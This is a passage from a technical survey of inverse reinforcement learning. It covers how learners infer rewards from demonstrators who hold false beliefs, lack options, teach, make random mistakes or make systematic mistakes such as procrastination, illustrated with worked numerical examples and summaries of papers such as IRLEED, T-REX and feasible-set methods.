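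Their agents also update beliefs by Bayes' rule, which people do not always do. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who keeps forgetting a password. A model that does not account for forgetting might infer that this person enjoys resetting passwords.

Beliefs can also improve during the demonstrations. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies demonstrators who perform badly at first and get better. It proves guarantees for some ways of inferring such a demonstrator's reward and shows that in other cases no guarantee is possible. Researchers still don't routinely infer beliefs and rewards together. *MA-UITD* (2026), an IRL method for several interacting agents, estimates the agents' beliefs from their behaviour, then uses those estimates to infer rewards, and leaves joint inference to future work.

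### When the demonstrator knows more than the learner

A commuter hears on the radio that the short road to work is blocked, and takes a detour. The learner, which doesn't have this information, compares two hypotheses: the commuter likes short trips and takes the detour 10% of the time when the short road is open, or likes the scenery and takes it 80% of the time. If the learner assumes that the road is open, the detour favours the scenery hypothesis by a factor of 8.

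Now suppose the learner allows a 10% chance that the road is blocked, in which case everyone takes the detour. The probability of a detour becomes 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19 for the commuter who likes short trips and 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.82 for the other, so the factor falls to 4.3. If the learner already knows that this commuter likes short trips, seeing the detour raises the learner's probability of a blockage from 10% to 53%.

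*Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) applies the same reasoning to an observer that watches a fully informed agent and infers the agent's goal and the hidden state of the world together. The observer needs a reasonable prior for the hidden facts, because if it can assume the agent has any private information at all, it can reconcile any action with any preference.

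### Mistaken ideas about how things work

A hotel guest who wants hot water turns the left tap, and cold water comes out. She was right about the state of the bathroom but wrong about its dynamics, meaning what turning each tap does. A learner that assumes she understands the plumbing will infer that she wanted cold water.

In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) call a person's beliefs about how actions change the environment an internal dynamics model. Their method assumes that people act nearly optimally according to those beliefs. It first infers the internal dynamics model from the person's actions on tasks where the learner already knows the reward, then uses that model to infer what the person wants on new tasks. It needs several known tasks because the actions on a single task could all be explained by a belief that every action leads straight to the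 goal.

They tested this on simulated users in a 7 × 7 grid who confused the controls and might, for example, press "left" and move down. Standard maximum-entropy IRL failed to learn the users' rewards when it assumed they knew the controls, but learned the rewards accurately when it used the estimated internal dynamics. Estimating the reward and the internal dynamics together worked better than chance but much worse than the two-step method.

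Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. They played as if the game ran more slowly than it did. Reddy and colleagues built an assistant that estimated where the player meant each keypress to take the craft and chose the action that would take it there. With the assistant, players landed successfully more often and crashed less. Their average agreement with the statement "my intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

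This is good evidence that the assistant helped, but weaker evidence that it had correctly inferred the players' beliefs, because it also cut the craft's average speed by 30%. Slower flight would help players who understood the physics perfectly but reacted slowly. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that people may know the true dynamics and still plan with a simpler version because that takes less effort. They tested reward learning only on simulated users. The method also needs tasks where the learner already knows what people want, which are easy to arrange in a game with flags but hard to arrange for human values in general.

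### Options the person did not have

If a learner wrongly thinks someone could have taken an action, it may conclude that the person wanted to avoid it. Suppose a driver parks in a paid garage every morning. There is a free space on the street, but it is for residents only, and the learner doesn't know that. It considers two possible drivers:

| Driver | Value of street | Value of garage | Value of going home |
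|---|---|---|---|
| Likes free parking | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Dislikes street parking | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The driver's only real options are the garage and going home. With β = 1, a driver who likes free parking and one who dislikes street parking both choose the garage with probability 0.73, so her choice doesn't show which kind she is. A learner that counts the street as an option assigns the garage a probability of 0.245 if she likes free parking and 0.576 if she dislikes street parking. Each morning she chooses the garage therefore raises the learner's odds that she dislikes street parking by a factor of 2.35, and ten such mornings raise them by a factor of about 5,200. If this learner later chooses parking for her, it will pay for a garage even when there is a free space she is allowed to use.

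Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, study errors that arise when the learner is wrong about the choice set, which is everything the person could have done. The learner may, for instance, include an option that the person didn't notice. In their example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging without seeing the cheaper pack, and a robot infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging and high prices.

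They sorted the errors into five classes and tested each on simulated people crossing 20 × 20 grids with patches of lava. Regret here is the true reward lost compared with a learner with the right choice set. It can be negative because a wrong set sometimes leads to a better guess by luck.

| Class | Learner's set | Could the person take the best option in either set? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
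| A1 | Too small | Yes | 0.04 |
| A2 | Too large | Yes | −0.04 |
| A3 | Some options missing, some extra | Yes | −0.001 |
| B2 | Too large | No | 0.228 |
| B3 | Some options missing, some extra | No | 2.059 |

The table leaves out cases where the person does something outside the learner's set. In those cases, the learner can detect that its set is wrong and switch to a safe default.

Median regret was zero in every class, so most errors did not reduce the robot's reward. Freedman and colleagues also prove that regret averages exactly zero if the person would make the same choice from either set and the two sets are as likely to be swapped between person and learner as not. An equal gain then cancels each loss. This result covers A1 and A2 taken together, but not a learner that always errs in the same direction.

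B3 is the severe class, with a maximum regret of 24.7. Suppose the driver can choose only between the garage and a more expensive valet service, but the learner models her choice as one between the garage and free street parking. She picks the garage because it is cheaper than the valet. In the learner's model the garage is the more expensive option, so it infers that she likes paying, when she was trying to pay less.

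Freedman and colleagues suggest that learners should err towards large choice sets, since this makes A2 more likely and B3 less likely. But a large set can also produce B2, as in the garage example with the residents-only space. The advice therefore works best where people can usually take the option they like most. The experiments don't show how often that is, because most of the choice sets were random. In a further test, simulated people considered only routes that ended at the goal, while the robot also considered one that avoided the lava altogether. This extra route produced a regret of 0.666.

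People also try things and fail. *Getting to Know One Another* (Lee, Fong and colleagues, 2020) defines a person's capability as the probability that an attempted action succeeds, and estimates it separately from the physics of the task. If a shopper reaches for a jar and drops it, a learner that records only what ends up in the basket will infer that she didn't want it, while one that also records the attempt can infer that she did. In a shopping task with 28 people, a robot that modelled capabilities this way earned higher rewards. The approach can't help when a shopper wants a jar on a high shelf but never reaches for it because she knows she is too short.

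### Demonstrating in order to teach

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) argues against assuming that demonstrators simply do the task as well as possible. Someone teaching another person to make coffee, for example, might explain the steps or show where the spare coffee is, which teaches more than making the coffee as quickly as possible. In cooperative IRL, a person and a robot play a game in which both receive the person's reward but only the person knows what it is, so the person has a reason to teach the robot.

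In their example, the person values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ. She makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her, and one item of each kind is worth 1. If she ignores the robot, she makes two staples. The robot learns only that she prefers staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, she gives up 0.02 on her own items, but the robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

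More generally, making two staples leads to a total of 92(1 − θ), and making one of each leads to 51. So she should make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. If she ignored the robot, she would make one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5. A robot that does not realise she is teaching will infer that θ is 0.5, which is slightly wrong, but making 50 of each is still its best choice.

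Real people also change their behaviour when they teach. In *Showing versus Doing* (2026, first presented at a conference in 2016), Ho, Littman and colleagues had 60 people cross a grid of coloured tiles. Some colours were safe and others lost them points. People who were only doing the task took efficient routes. When people knew that a learner would see their route, they wandered over several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when plain ones were available, and sometimes walked in loops. A standard IRL algorithm learned more accurate rewards from the teachers, even though it assumed that they were only doing the task.

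In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) consider whether a learner should take teaching into account. They compare two kinds of demonstrator: a literal human, who just does the task, and a pedagogic human, who chooses actions that will inform a robot. A literal robot assumes its demonstrator is literal, and a pedagogic robot assumes its demonstrator is pedagogic.

They imagine a robot trying to learn whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, a literal human is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, but a pedagogic human always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts out undecided and sees someone take the pavement. A robot that assumes the human is literal becomes two-thirds sure that the grass is forbidden. A robot that assumes she is pedagogic becomes certain, because a teacher would have used the grass if she could. If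 the grass was allowed and the person was not teaching, the second robot is now certain of something false. If she was teaching, the first robot is only less sure than it could be.

Milli and Dragan prove that this imbalance holds in every game where the human and robot share the same payoff. Write U(human, robot) for that payoff:

U(pedagogic, pedagogic) ≥ U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pedagogic)

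The first and last steps hold because each robot responds as well as possible to the human it assumes. The middle step holds if people who teach a literal robot do at least as well as people who ignore it. Mistaking a teacher for someone who is just doing the task is therefore never worse than the reverse mistake. When the human teaches as the model predicts, though, a pedagogic robot still does at least as well as a literal one.

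On the data from Ho and colleagues, the literal robot was more accurate than the pedagogic robot with people who were only doing the task. It was also slightly more accurate with people who were trying to teach, but that difference was not statistically significant. One reason is that people vary, and the pedagogic model fitted only 70% of the teachers better than the literal model did. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) points out that teaching well is also hard, because the person has to think about how the robot learns as well as about the task. But when Milli and Dragan simulated a population in which only 70% of teachers followed the pedagogic model, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell only to 90%, which was still better than the literal robot's. Real teachers must therefore differ from the model in other ways too.

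Surprisingly, the pedagogic model predicted the teachers' actions better than the literal model did, but led to worse guesses about the reward. Milli and Dragan use nine made-up observations to show how this can happen. One model makes the observed behaviour four times as probable as the other does, but gives the true rewards a lower joint probability (0.125 against 0.148). Its advantage comes from predicting an action that only one reward could produce, and either model would identify the reward from that action. It does worse on the ambiguous action, where the inferred reward depends on which model is used.

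The literal assumption is the safer default on this evidence, which comes from only one task with eight possible rewards, where a coloured tile could be neutral or bad but never good. If the robot had also considered that tiles could be good, it might have inferred that someone walking in loops over purple tiles liked them.

### Observations that would separate the explanations

The woman who goes to the closed cafe may like the walk or think that the cafe is open. She may also have locked herself out of her house, so that staying at home was not an option, or she may be showing a guest the way. A recording of one trip fits all four explanations. To separate them, the learner needs to see what she does when one of these facts changes and her preferences stay the same:

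- If she stops going once she has read the new opening hours, she was probably going for the coffee.
- If she stays at home once she has her key back, she was probably just locked out.
- If she never goes without a guest, she was probably showing the way.
- If she still goes alone, with her key in her pocket and knowing that the cafe is shut, she probably likes the walk.

A learner that can interact with people can create such comparisons. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a robot that finds features of a task that the first demonstrations give little information about, and then asks for more demonstrations in which the person pays attention to those features. If someone steers a robot arm over a laptop at first but avoids the laptop once asked to think about it, she had probably overlooked it. If she still steers over it, she probably doesn't mind the arm passing there. The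 method assumes that the request changes only her attention. If she takes the request as a hint about what the robot ought to do, she may start avoiding the laptop for that reason alone.

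## Demonstrators who make random mistakes

A driver who knows the road, can take any route and isn't teaching anyone will still sometimes miss a turn. If her mistakes are random, a learning algorithm can allow for them, provided it has a rough estimate of how often she makes them or how much worse off they leave her.

### Optimal, nearly optimal and noisy demonstrators

An optimal demonstrator always takes an action with the highest Q. An ε-suboptimal demonstrator may take worse actions, as long as she loses no more than ε of total reward. In the parking example, waiting one step beside the free space lowers the driver's value from 9 to 8.1, which is allowed if ε is 1 but not if it is 0.5. The bound limits how much reward she can lose through mistakes in total, but it doesn't specify the probability of any particular mistake.

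A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator can make any mistake, but the more reward a mistake loses, the less often she makes it. When she is beside the space, she waits with probability 0.29 if β = 1 and 0.01 if β = 5. Under the usual definition, given in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), she values each action as if she would make no later mistakes.

Suppose she reaches the spot beside the space ten times, drives in nine times and waits once. If the learner assumes that she is optimal, both actions must be equally good. This rules out the reward of 1 for being parked, along with every other reward that puts being parked above standing beside the space. A Boltzmann learner only lowers the odds of the parking reward. With β = 1, that reward would be about 34 times as likely as no preference at all if she drove in all ten times, and it is still about 14 times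 as likely with one wait among the ten. With β = 5, the same wait cuts the ratio from about 920 to 10, because the learner expects fewer mistakes when β is higher.

Maximum-entropy behaviour is easy to confuse with the Boltzmann model, and some authors use the same name for both. It replaces the value of a state with a "soft" value that counts every option available there:

V_soft(s) = (1/β) · log Σₐ exp(β · Q_soft(s, a))

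A state with many good options therefore has a higher soft value than a state with one equally good option. This can reverse what a learner infers. Suppose a diner at a crossroads can turn left towards one restaurant or right towards ten equally good ones, and he turns right 75% of the time. With β = 1, the Boltzmann learner compares the best dinner on each side and infers that the restaurants on the right are better by 1.10. Under the maximum-entropy model, a diner with no preference would turn right ten times in eleven. This diner turns right less often than that, so the maximum-entropy learner infers that the restaurant on the left is better by 1.20.

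### What β does to the inferred reward

When a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator has two actions and picks the better one with probability p,

β × gap = log(p / (1 − p))

where the gap is the difference in Q between the actions. If she picks one action 75% of the time, the right-hand side is log 3, or 1.10. The gap is then 1.10 if β = 1 and 0.22 if β = 5.

The size of the gap matters when the learner compares it with something else the demonstrator cares about. If each minute of delay is known to lower her reward by 0.5, a gap of 1.10 means she would accept a delay of up to 2.2 minutes to get the better action. A gap of 0.22 means she would accept only about 26 seconds.

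*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that most current Bayesian methods require the designer to choose β, and leaves it to future work to estimate β from the demonstrations. A constant β also cannot describe someone who improves with practice. Abdel Sadek and colleagues represent such a demonstrator by combining the Boltzmann rule with a reward estimate that becomes more accurate over time.

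### Pooling careful and careless people

Suppose a careful demonstrator picks the better of two actions 95% of the time and a random one picks it 50% of the time. With β = 1, the careful demonstrator's choices imply a gap of log 19, or 2.94. If each supplies half the data, the better action makes up 72.5% of the choices. A learner that treats the two as one person then estimates a gap of 0.97, about a third of the careful demonstrator's, and more data from the same two people will not correct this.

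The learner still ranks the better action higher, so the error may be harmless for this one choice. It does more harm when the learner has to compare several choices. If the careful driver drives by day and by night but the random driver drives only at night, the learner will infer that staying in lane matters a third as much at night as by day.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2025) proves that maximum-entropy IRL on pooled data yields a policy that earns exactly the demonstrators' average reward, if each of them supplies the same number of demonstrations. This is because the policy matches their average feature totals, and the true reward is a weighted sum of those features. But the result applies to the noisy policy the fit produces, and an agent that optimises the fitted reward can do better than the average. In the example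 with two actions, it would always pick the better one.

### Ranked demonstrations

Two methods from 2019 tried to do better than the demonstrators by using information about which demonstrations were better. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) introduced T-REX, short for trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation. Someone first ranks a set of imperfect demonstrations. The learner then fits a reward function under which the better demonstration in each pair tends to have the higher total, using

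P(j is better than i) = exp(r(j)) / (exp(r(i)) + exp(r(j)))

where r(i) is the total reward of demonstration i. Finally, an agent learns to maximise the fitted reward. If the ranked demonstrations show a robot walking 10, 20 and 30 metres, a reward that rises with distance fits the ranking, and the agent will try to walk further than 30 metres. T-REX outperformed its demonstrators on Atari video games and tolerated a modest number of ranking errors. It can also extrapolate the wrong trend. If the robot swung its arms more on the longer walks, a reward for swinging its arms fits the ranking equally well.

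*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) removed the need for a person to rank demonstrations. Its method, D-REX, trains a policy to copy the demonstrations and then runs it with increasing amounts of random noise. It ranks the runs with less noise above those with more, and uses this ranking as input to T-REX.

*Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) objects that more noise may not always mean worse performance in complex tasks. For example, a copied policy might leave a robot stuck in a corner when a few random moves would free it, yet D-REX would rank the copied policy above the noisier one.

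### Estimating each person's skill

Beliaev and Pedarsani's method, IRLEED, needs no ranking, only a label showing who gave each demonstration. It assumes that everyone shares one underlying reward, but gives each person their own β and their own deviation from that reward. The deviation represents a mistaken idea of what is good, and β represents how reliably the person acts on it. The method repeats these steps:

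1. Predict each person's behaviour from the current estimates, using the soft values of the maximum-entropy model.
2. Compare the predicted feature totals with the recorded ones.
3. Adjust the shared reward to reduce the differences, giving more weight to people with a high β.
4. Adjust each person's deviation to fit that person's own record.
5. Raise a person's β if the recorded behaviour earns more than predicted under that person's own estimated reward, and lower it if it earns less.

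In the earlier example, a learner that fits a separate β to each demonstrator can set the random demonstrator's β to zero, which gives the random choices no weight. With the careful demonstrator's β fixed at 1, the gap then returns to 2.94.

Beliaev and Pedarsani first tested IRLEED on simulated demonstrators in a grid world, with 121 combinations of noise and deviation. On average it did 30.3% better than pooled maximum-entropy IRL. They then tested it on Lunar Lander, the spacecraft game from the previous section. When the simulated demonstrators were both noisy and biased, their average score was 46% of the best demonstrator's. Inverse soft-Q learning, which IRLEED extends in this test, reached 68% of the best demonstrator's score without the skill estimates and 128% with them. When the demonstrators were all good, the estimates made almost no difference.

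The only test with human data used two Atari games. Adding recordings of human players to those of a trained program raised IRLEED's score from 768 to 910 in Space Invaders and from 8,049 to 9,336 in Qbert, while inverse soft-Q learning barely improved. But the human recordings were browser screenshots, with different colours and timing from the simulated game, so the gain may come from handling mismatched recordings as much as human mistakes.

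IRLEED is not guaranteed to find the true reward. A shared reward of zero fits the data if each person's deviation explains everything that person did. Beliaev and Pedarsani discourage this by penalising large deviations. The penalty cannot remove a deviation that everyone shares. Such errors do not average out, so they end up in the shared reward. Beliaev and Pedarsani examined the inferred reward only in the grid world. In their other experiments, they measured how well the resulting policy scored.

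### Skill that varies with the situation

The same person may make more driving mistakes in a tight garage than on a motorway. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, replaces the constant β with a function of the state, β(s), so that the probability of a path falls as the sum of β(s) × cost(s) over the states it visits rises.

The formula contains only the product of β and the penalty. If the learner doubles the penalty for being in the garage and halves the driver's β there, its predictions stay the same. Lerner proposes using several people who share a goal but differ in skill. This is not enough, because the learner can also double the penalty and halve everyone's β in the garage. Comparing people shows who is more reliable there, but the learner needs a further restriction on β to find out how much the garage matters. Lerner restricts β to a weighted sum of known features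 of the state. In a preliminary grid-world test, the method recovered the settings of simulated agents, but Lerner did not complete the planned experiments with people playing the cooking game Overcooked.

Other methods avoid the problem by using outside information about when people are reliable. *Robots That Know What to Ask* uses a separate β for each feature of the task, and changes it once the robot has asked the person to attend to that feature. It tunes the high and low values on simulated feedback. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) uses people's choices between pairs of language-model answers, and varies β for each comparison according to the expected reliability of the feedback.

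### Mistakes as evidence about the reward

Mistakes can also give the learner information that an expert's behaviour cannot. Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, give the example of a driver learning a new racing circuit. She gets into dangerous situations that an expert would avoid, and her reactions show which ones she wants to get out of. Their method uses the changes in her policy from one stage of training to the next. It assumes that each change follows the direction in which her expected reward rises fastest, and finds the reward weights that best predict the changes. It needs recordings of her driving in chronological order.

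Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Sub-optimal Experts mitigate Ambiguity in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, combine an optimal expert with imperfect demonstrators. The learner knows an upper bound on how much less reward each imperfect demonstrator earns than the expert.

In the simplest example, the expert takes action 1, the imperfect demonstrator takes action 2, and they behave identically afterwards. The rewards for these actions, r₁ and r₂, lie between 0 and 1. The expert's choice shows only that r₁ ≥ r₂. If the imperfect demonstrator is known to earn at most 0.5 less than the expert, then r₁ − r₂ ≤ 0.5, which rules out a quarter of the reward pairs consistent with the expert's choice.

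The same reasoning narrows the feasible reward set in larger tasks. In that set's formula, A(s, a) is a penalty of any size for an action that the expert never takes. An imperfect demonstrator who takes some of these actions cannot run up more in expected discounted penalties than her bound allows. For a single action, this gives

A(s, a) ≤ bound / (expected discounted visits to s × probability of taking a there)

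A mistake the imperfect demonstrator makes all the time must therefore reduce her reward only slightly, while one she rarely makes could reduce it a lot. If she does exactly what the expert does, she adds no information.

The smaller set can be harder to estimate. Poiani and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the learner needs at least as much data as it would with the expert alone. In some tasks it needs much more, because it must also estimate how often the imperfect demonstrators take their rarest actions.

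### Learning without an optimal demonstrator

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, go further and drop the expert. They give each demonstrator k a bound εₖ and keep every reward function r that satisfies

(best possible total under r) − (demonstrator k's total under r) ≤ εₖ

for all the demonstrators at once. Rewards have to add up to one across all pairs of state and action, because otherwise the learner could meet any bound by shrinking every reward.

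Suppose three drivers pass the same three junctions. Left is the better turn at every junction, and each wrong turn lowers the driver's reward by 1. Ana turns right at the first junction, Ben at the second and Cleo at the third, and each turns left at the other two. The learner knows only that nobody makes more than one wrong turn. The table shows how many wrong turns each driver would have made under every possible combination of better turns.

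| Better turn at each junction | Ana's wrong turns | Ben's | Cleo's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, left, left | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right, left, left | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Left, right, left | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Left, left, right | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Right, right, left | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Right, left, right | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Left, right, right | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Right, right, right | 2 | 2 | 2 |

All the drivers are within the bound only in the first row, so the learner finds the correct answer even though none of them is optimal. The number of trips each driver makes does not affect this answer. But if Ana supplied 80% of the trips, a learner that pooled the data would conclude that turning right at the first junction is better, because most trips would turn right there.

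Each new demonstrator adds a condition, so the set of possible rewards can shrink but not grow. It does shrink if the new demonstrator's bound is lower than her loss under at least one of the remaining rewards. Kim and colleagues also give a simpler test, which uses a reward that is equal for everything earlier demonstrators did and zero for anything else. Under this reward, the earlier demonstrators are all optimal, but a new demonstrator who spends time on actions they never took incurs a loss. If her bound is smaller than that loss, her demonstrations rule this reward out.

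Two guarantees hold for the remaining rewards if the bounds do not exclude the true rewards. The first applies when some weighted mix of the demonstrators behaves almost like the optimal policy and has a small average bound. The optimal policy is then nearly the best under every remaining reward.

The second, the coverage theorem, does not require anyone to be close to optimal. It requires that for every seriously wrong reward, the learner can find a correct reward and a demonstrator who meet two conditions:

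- under the correct reward, the demonstrator's loss is already close to her bound;
- moving from the correct reward to the wrong one raises the optimal policy's total by more than hers.

Her loss under the wrong reward then exceeds her bound, so the learner can reject that reward. In the table, every driver's loss equals the bound under the correct answer, and each wrong answer puts at least one driver's loss above it.

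### Where the other methods fail

Kim and colleagues also construct cases in which their own first guarantee is arbitrarily tight, but a maximum-entropy method and a ranking method still get the reward badly wrong.

The maximum-entropy case has two actions. One good demonstrator nearly always takes the right action and has a small bound. Many bad demonstrators always take the wrong one, and their bound is so loose that it rules out nothing, so they have no effect on the feasible-set method's result. The maximum-entropy method uses the bounds to fix a positive β for each person in advance, so every bad demonstrator has some influence and enough of them outweigh the good one. If everyone has a β of 1 and the good demonstrator is right 99% of the time, three bad demonstrators are enough to make the wrong action look better by the largest margin the method allows.

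This failure depends on giving the crowd a positive β. A designer who knows that the crowd's bound is uninformative could set the crowd's β to zero, and the maximum-entropy method would then get the answer right. Estimating β from the data, as IRLEED does, would not reliably help, because the data fit best if the wrong action is the better one, the crowd is perfectly reliable and the good demonstrator is choosing at random. The feasible-set method avoids the failure because it is given information about which demonstrators are reliable.

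In the ranking case, one demonstrator always takes the best of three actions, two nearly always take the second-best, and a fourth takes the third. The learner's rankings place each of the first three demonstrators above the fourth, but don't compare those three with each other. Two of the three comparisons favour the second-best action, so T-REX assigns all the reward to that action. One more comparison, ranking the best demonstrator above either of the two middle ones, would give the best action the highest reward. The feasible-set method already has equivalent information, because the best demonstrator's bound is zero.

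Demonstrators can't be ranked when they are equally good overall but good at different things, as Ana, Ben and Cleo are.

### Tests on grids and a language model

Kim and colleagues tested their method on 20 × 20 grids with 20 portals that offer shortcuts to the goal. A simulated demonstrator who doesn't know about a portal takes the ordinary route. In one set-up, each new demonstrator knows one more portal than the last, so the twentieth is optimal. In the other, each demonstrator knows only one portal, and no two know the same one. The score is the reward that the truly optimal policy loses under the inferred reward, so lower is better.

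| What the demonstrators know | Method | Score with 1 demonstrator | Score with 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more portal each time | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| One more portal each time | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| A different single portal each | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| A different single portal each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The last two rows support the coverage theorem. The feasible-set method improved greatly as the demonstrators together covered more portals, although each knew at most one. The maximum-entropy method could not discount the times demonstrators walked past a portal.

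However, a reward that is equal everywhere would get a perfect score of 0, because every policy does equally well under it. This reward also satisfies every bound. To avoid choosing it, Kim and colleagues pick the feasible reward that gives the demonstrators the largest advantage over a policy they assume is much worse. The results therefore depend on this comparison as well as on the bounds.

The comparison matters even more in their test with a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The task was to answer arithmetic questions by calling five tools, such as "add" and "divide". Each of five simulated demonstrators knew one tool and called a placeholder named "unknown" wherever the answer needed another. After training, the model had to score a correct answer above one with a single wrong tool name. With the feasible-set method, it did so 63.7% of the time after learning from one demonstrator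 and 75.2% after learning from all five. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32.3%, worse than guessing.

In Kim and colleagues' comparison policy, every tool call was "unknown". The demonstrators differed from it only where they had called the right tool, so the feasible-set method had a direct signal that "unknown" was bad. The maximum-entropy method had only the demonstrations, in which most tool calls could be "unknown". The test shows that the whole procedure works on a language model, but not how much of the improvement comes from the bounds.

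### Does anyone know the bounds?

Poiani and colleagues offer three ways to calculate a bound on how much reward a demonstrator loses. None requires knowing the reward itself, which the learner is still trying to find. All three work in principle, but the results are discouraging for a task like the parking example, where γ = 0.9 and rewards lie between 0 and 1. No policy can lose more than 10 in that task, so a bound of 10 or more adds no information.

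- If the demonstrator is optimal for different dynamics, the bound is 180 times the largest difference between the two sets of next-state probabilities, adding up the differences over all next states. For someone who drives as if the road were icy, with a success rate of 0.8 instead of 1, this gives 72.
- If she is optimal for a different discount factor, 0.8 instead of 0.9, the bound is exactly 10.
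- If her choices differ from the expert's only 5% of the time in any state, the bound is 1. This is useful for her total loss, but it may reveal nothing about a rare mistake. If she passes through a state only once and makes a mistake there 5% of the time, the bound caps the cost of that mistake at 1 / 0.05 = 20. No mistake can cost more than 10 here anyway, so this cap rules nothing out.

The third calculation also needs an expert to compare her with, which Kim and colleagues' method is meant to do without.

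In some fields people have other evidence of a demonstrator's skill, such as a racing driver's lap times. But lap times measure only part of what a driver cares about, so a limit on how many seconds a driver loses doesn't limit how much reward they lose.

Setting the bounds too high is safe but uninformative. If the learner in the junction example allows each person two wrong turns, five of the eight answers remain possible, including the one in which right is always better. Setting a bound too low can be worse. Suppose the learner wrongly assumes that Ana makes no wrong turns and allows Ben and Cleo two each. The only possible answer is then "right, left, left", so the learner adopts Ana's mistake and is certain of it. If it had allowed Ben and Cleo only one wrong turn each, no answer would have been possible, and it would at least have known that something was wrong.

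Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds may be unknown in practice. They suggest starting with loose bounds and tightening them gradually, while watching for violated constraints and checking performance on separate data. In both of their experiments they set every bound to 0.1, even though one grid-world demonstrator knew a single portal and another knew all twenty. One rough figure worked in these tasks, which is encouraging, but the researchers could check the results against a correct answer they had written themselves. Nobody has such an answer for human values, and violated constraints would not have revealed the mistake about Ana.

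## Demonstrators who make systematic mistakes

Random mistakes tend to cancel out over many choices because they point in different directions, whereas a systematic mistake recurs in the same direction. A learning algorithm designed for only random mistakes will infer a preference from the systematic one, and more examples of the mistake will strengthen that inference.

Suppose going to bed at eleven is worth 1 more to a woman than watching another episode of a series, but the next episode starts automatically and she watches it seven nights out of ten. A learner that assumes she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 compares two rewards, one under which bed is better by 1 and one under which the episode is. Each night she watches the episode, the learner multiplies the odds of the second reward by 2.7, and each night she goes to bed, it divides them by the same factor. After ten nights the odds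 have moved towards the wrong reward by a factor of 55, and after a hundred nights by about 2 × 10¹⁷. Changing β would not help, because a Boltzmann-rational person with any positive β is more likely to pick the better of two options.

Some recurring mistakes fade with practice, as they do for the improving demonstrators that Abdel Sadek and colleagues study. Others persist, as when someone puts off her tenth essay just as she put off her first.

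### Nine days to write a paper

Steinhardt and Evans give an example of procrastination. Alice has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Each day she either works, for a reward of -1, or waits, for a reward of 0. Finishing by day nine earns her a reward R, minus a tiny amount that grows with each day of delay. Alice waits for eight days and works on the ninth. The learner knows the reward for working is -1 and has to infer R.

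If Alice were fully rational, she would work on the first day if R is above 1 and never work if it is below 1. Steinhardt and Evans compared two learners. One assumed that Alice acts optimally apart from Boltzmann noise, and inferred the noise level together with R. The other also allowed for hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward t days away is weighted by 1/(1 + kt), and inferred the discounting strength k as well.

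After six days of waiting, the first learner was very confident that Alice did not care about the paper. When she finally did the work, its estimate of R returned to roughly its starting value. A reliable rational agent would have worked at once or not at all, so the learner attributed the whole record to noise and gained almost no information about R from nine days of observations. The second learner never became confident that Alice didn't care.

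The first learner could at least conclude that Alice acts at random, but a learner without that option becomes more wrong as it gets more data. To see this, we can fix β at 1, ignore the tiny penalty for lateness, and compare R = 0.5 with R = 2.5. If R is 2.5, the model gives Alice a probability of 0.5 of waiting on each of the first eight days, because she could just as well work later. If R is 0.5, that probability is 0.62. Eight days of waiting therefore favour the lower reward by a factor of 5.8, and the work on day nine only reduces this to 2.7. After ten papers that Alice puts off and finishes in the same way, the factor is about 18,000. The learner then assigns almost all its probability to Alice not caring about the papers, even though she finished every one.

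### Why tomorrow keeps looking better

Under exponential discounting, each further day of delay shrinks a reward by the same proportion, so the order of two plans never changes as time passes. Hyperbolic discounting is steep for the first few days and then flattens out. With k = 1 and a reward of 2.5 that arrives the day after the work, Alice's options look like this to her on any morning when at least two more days remain:

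| Plan | Cost as it looks now | Reward as it looks now | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work today | −1 | 2.5 / 2 = 1.25 | 0.25 |
| Work tomorrow | −1 / 2 = −0.5 | 2.5 / 3 = 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Work in two days | −1 / 3 = −0.33 | 2.5 / 4 = 0.63 | 0.29 |
| Never work | 0 | 0 | 0 |

She waits because working tomorrow looks best. The next morning, working that day is worth only 0.25 to her and working the day after is worth 0.33, so she waits again. On the ninth day she can't wait any longer, and she works because 0.25 is more than the zero she would get by not working.

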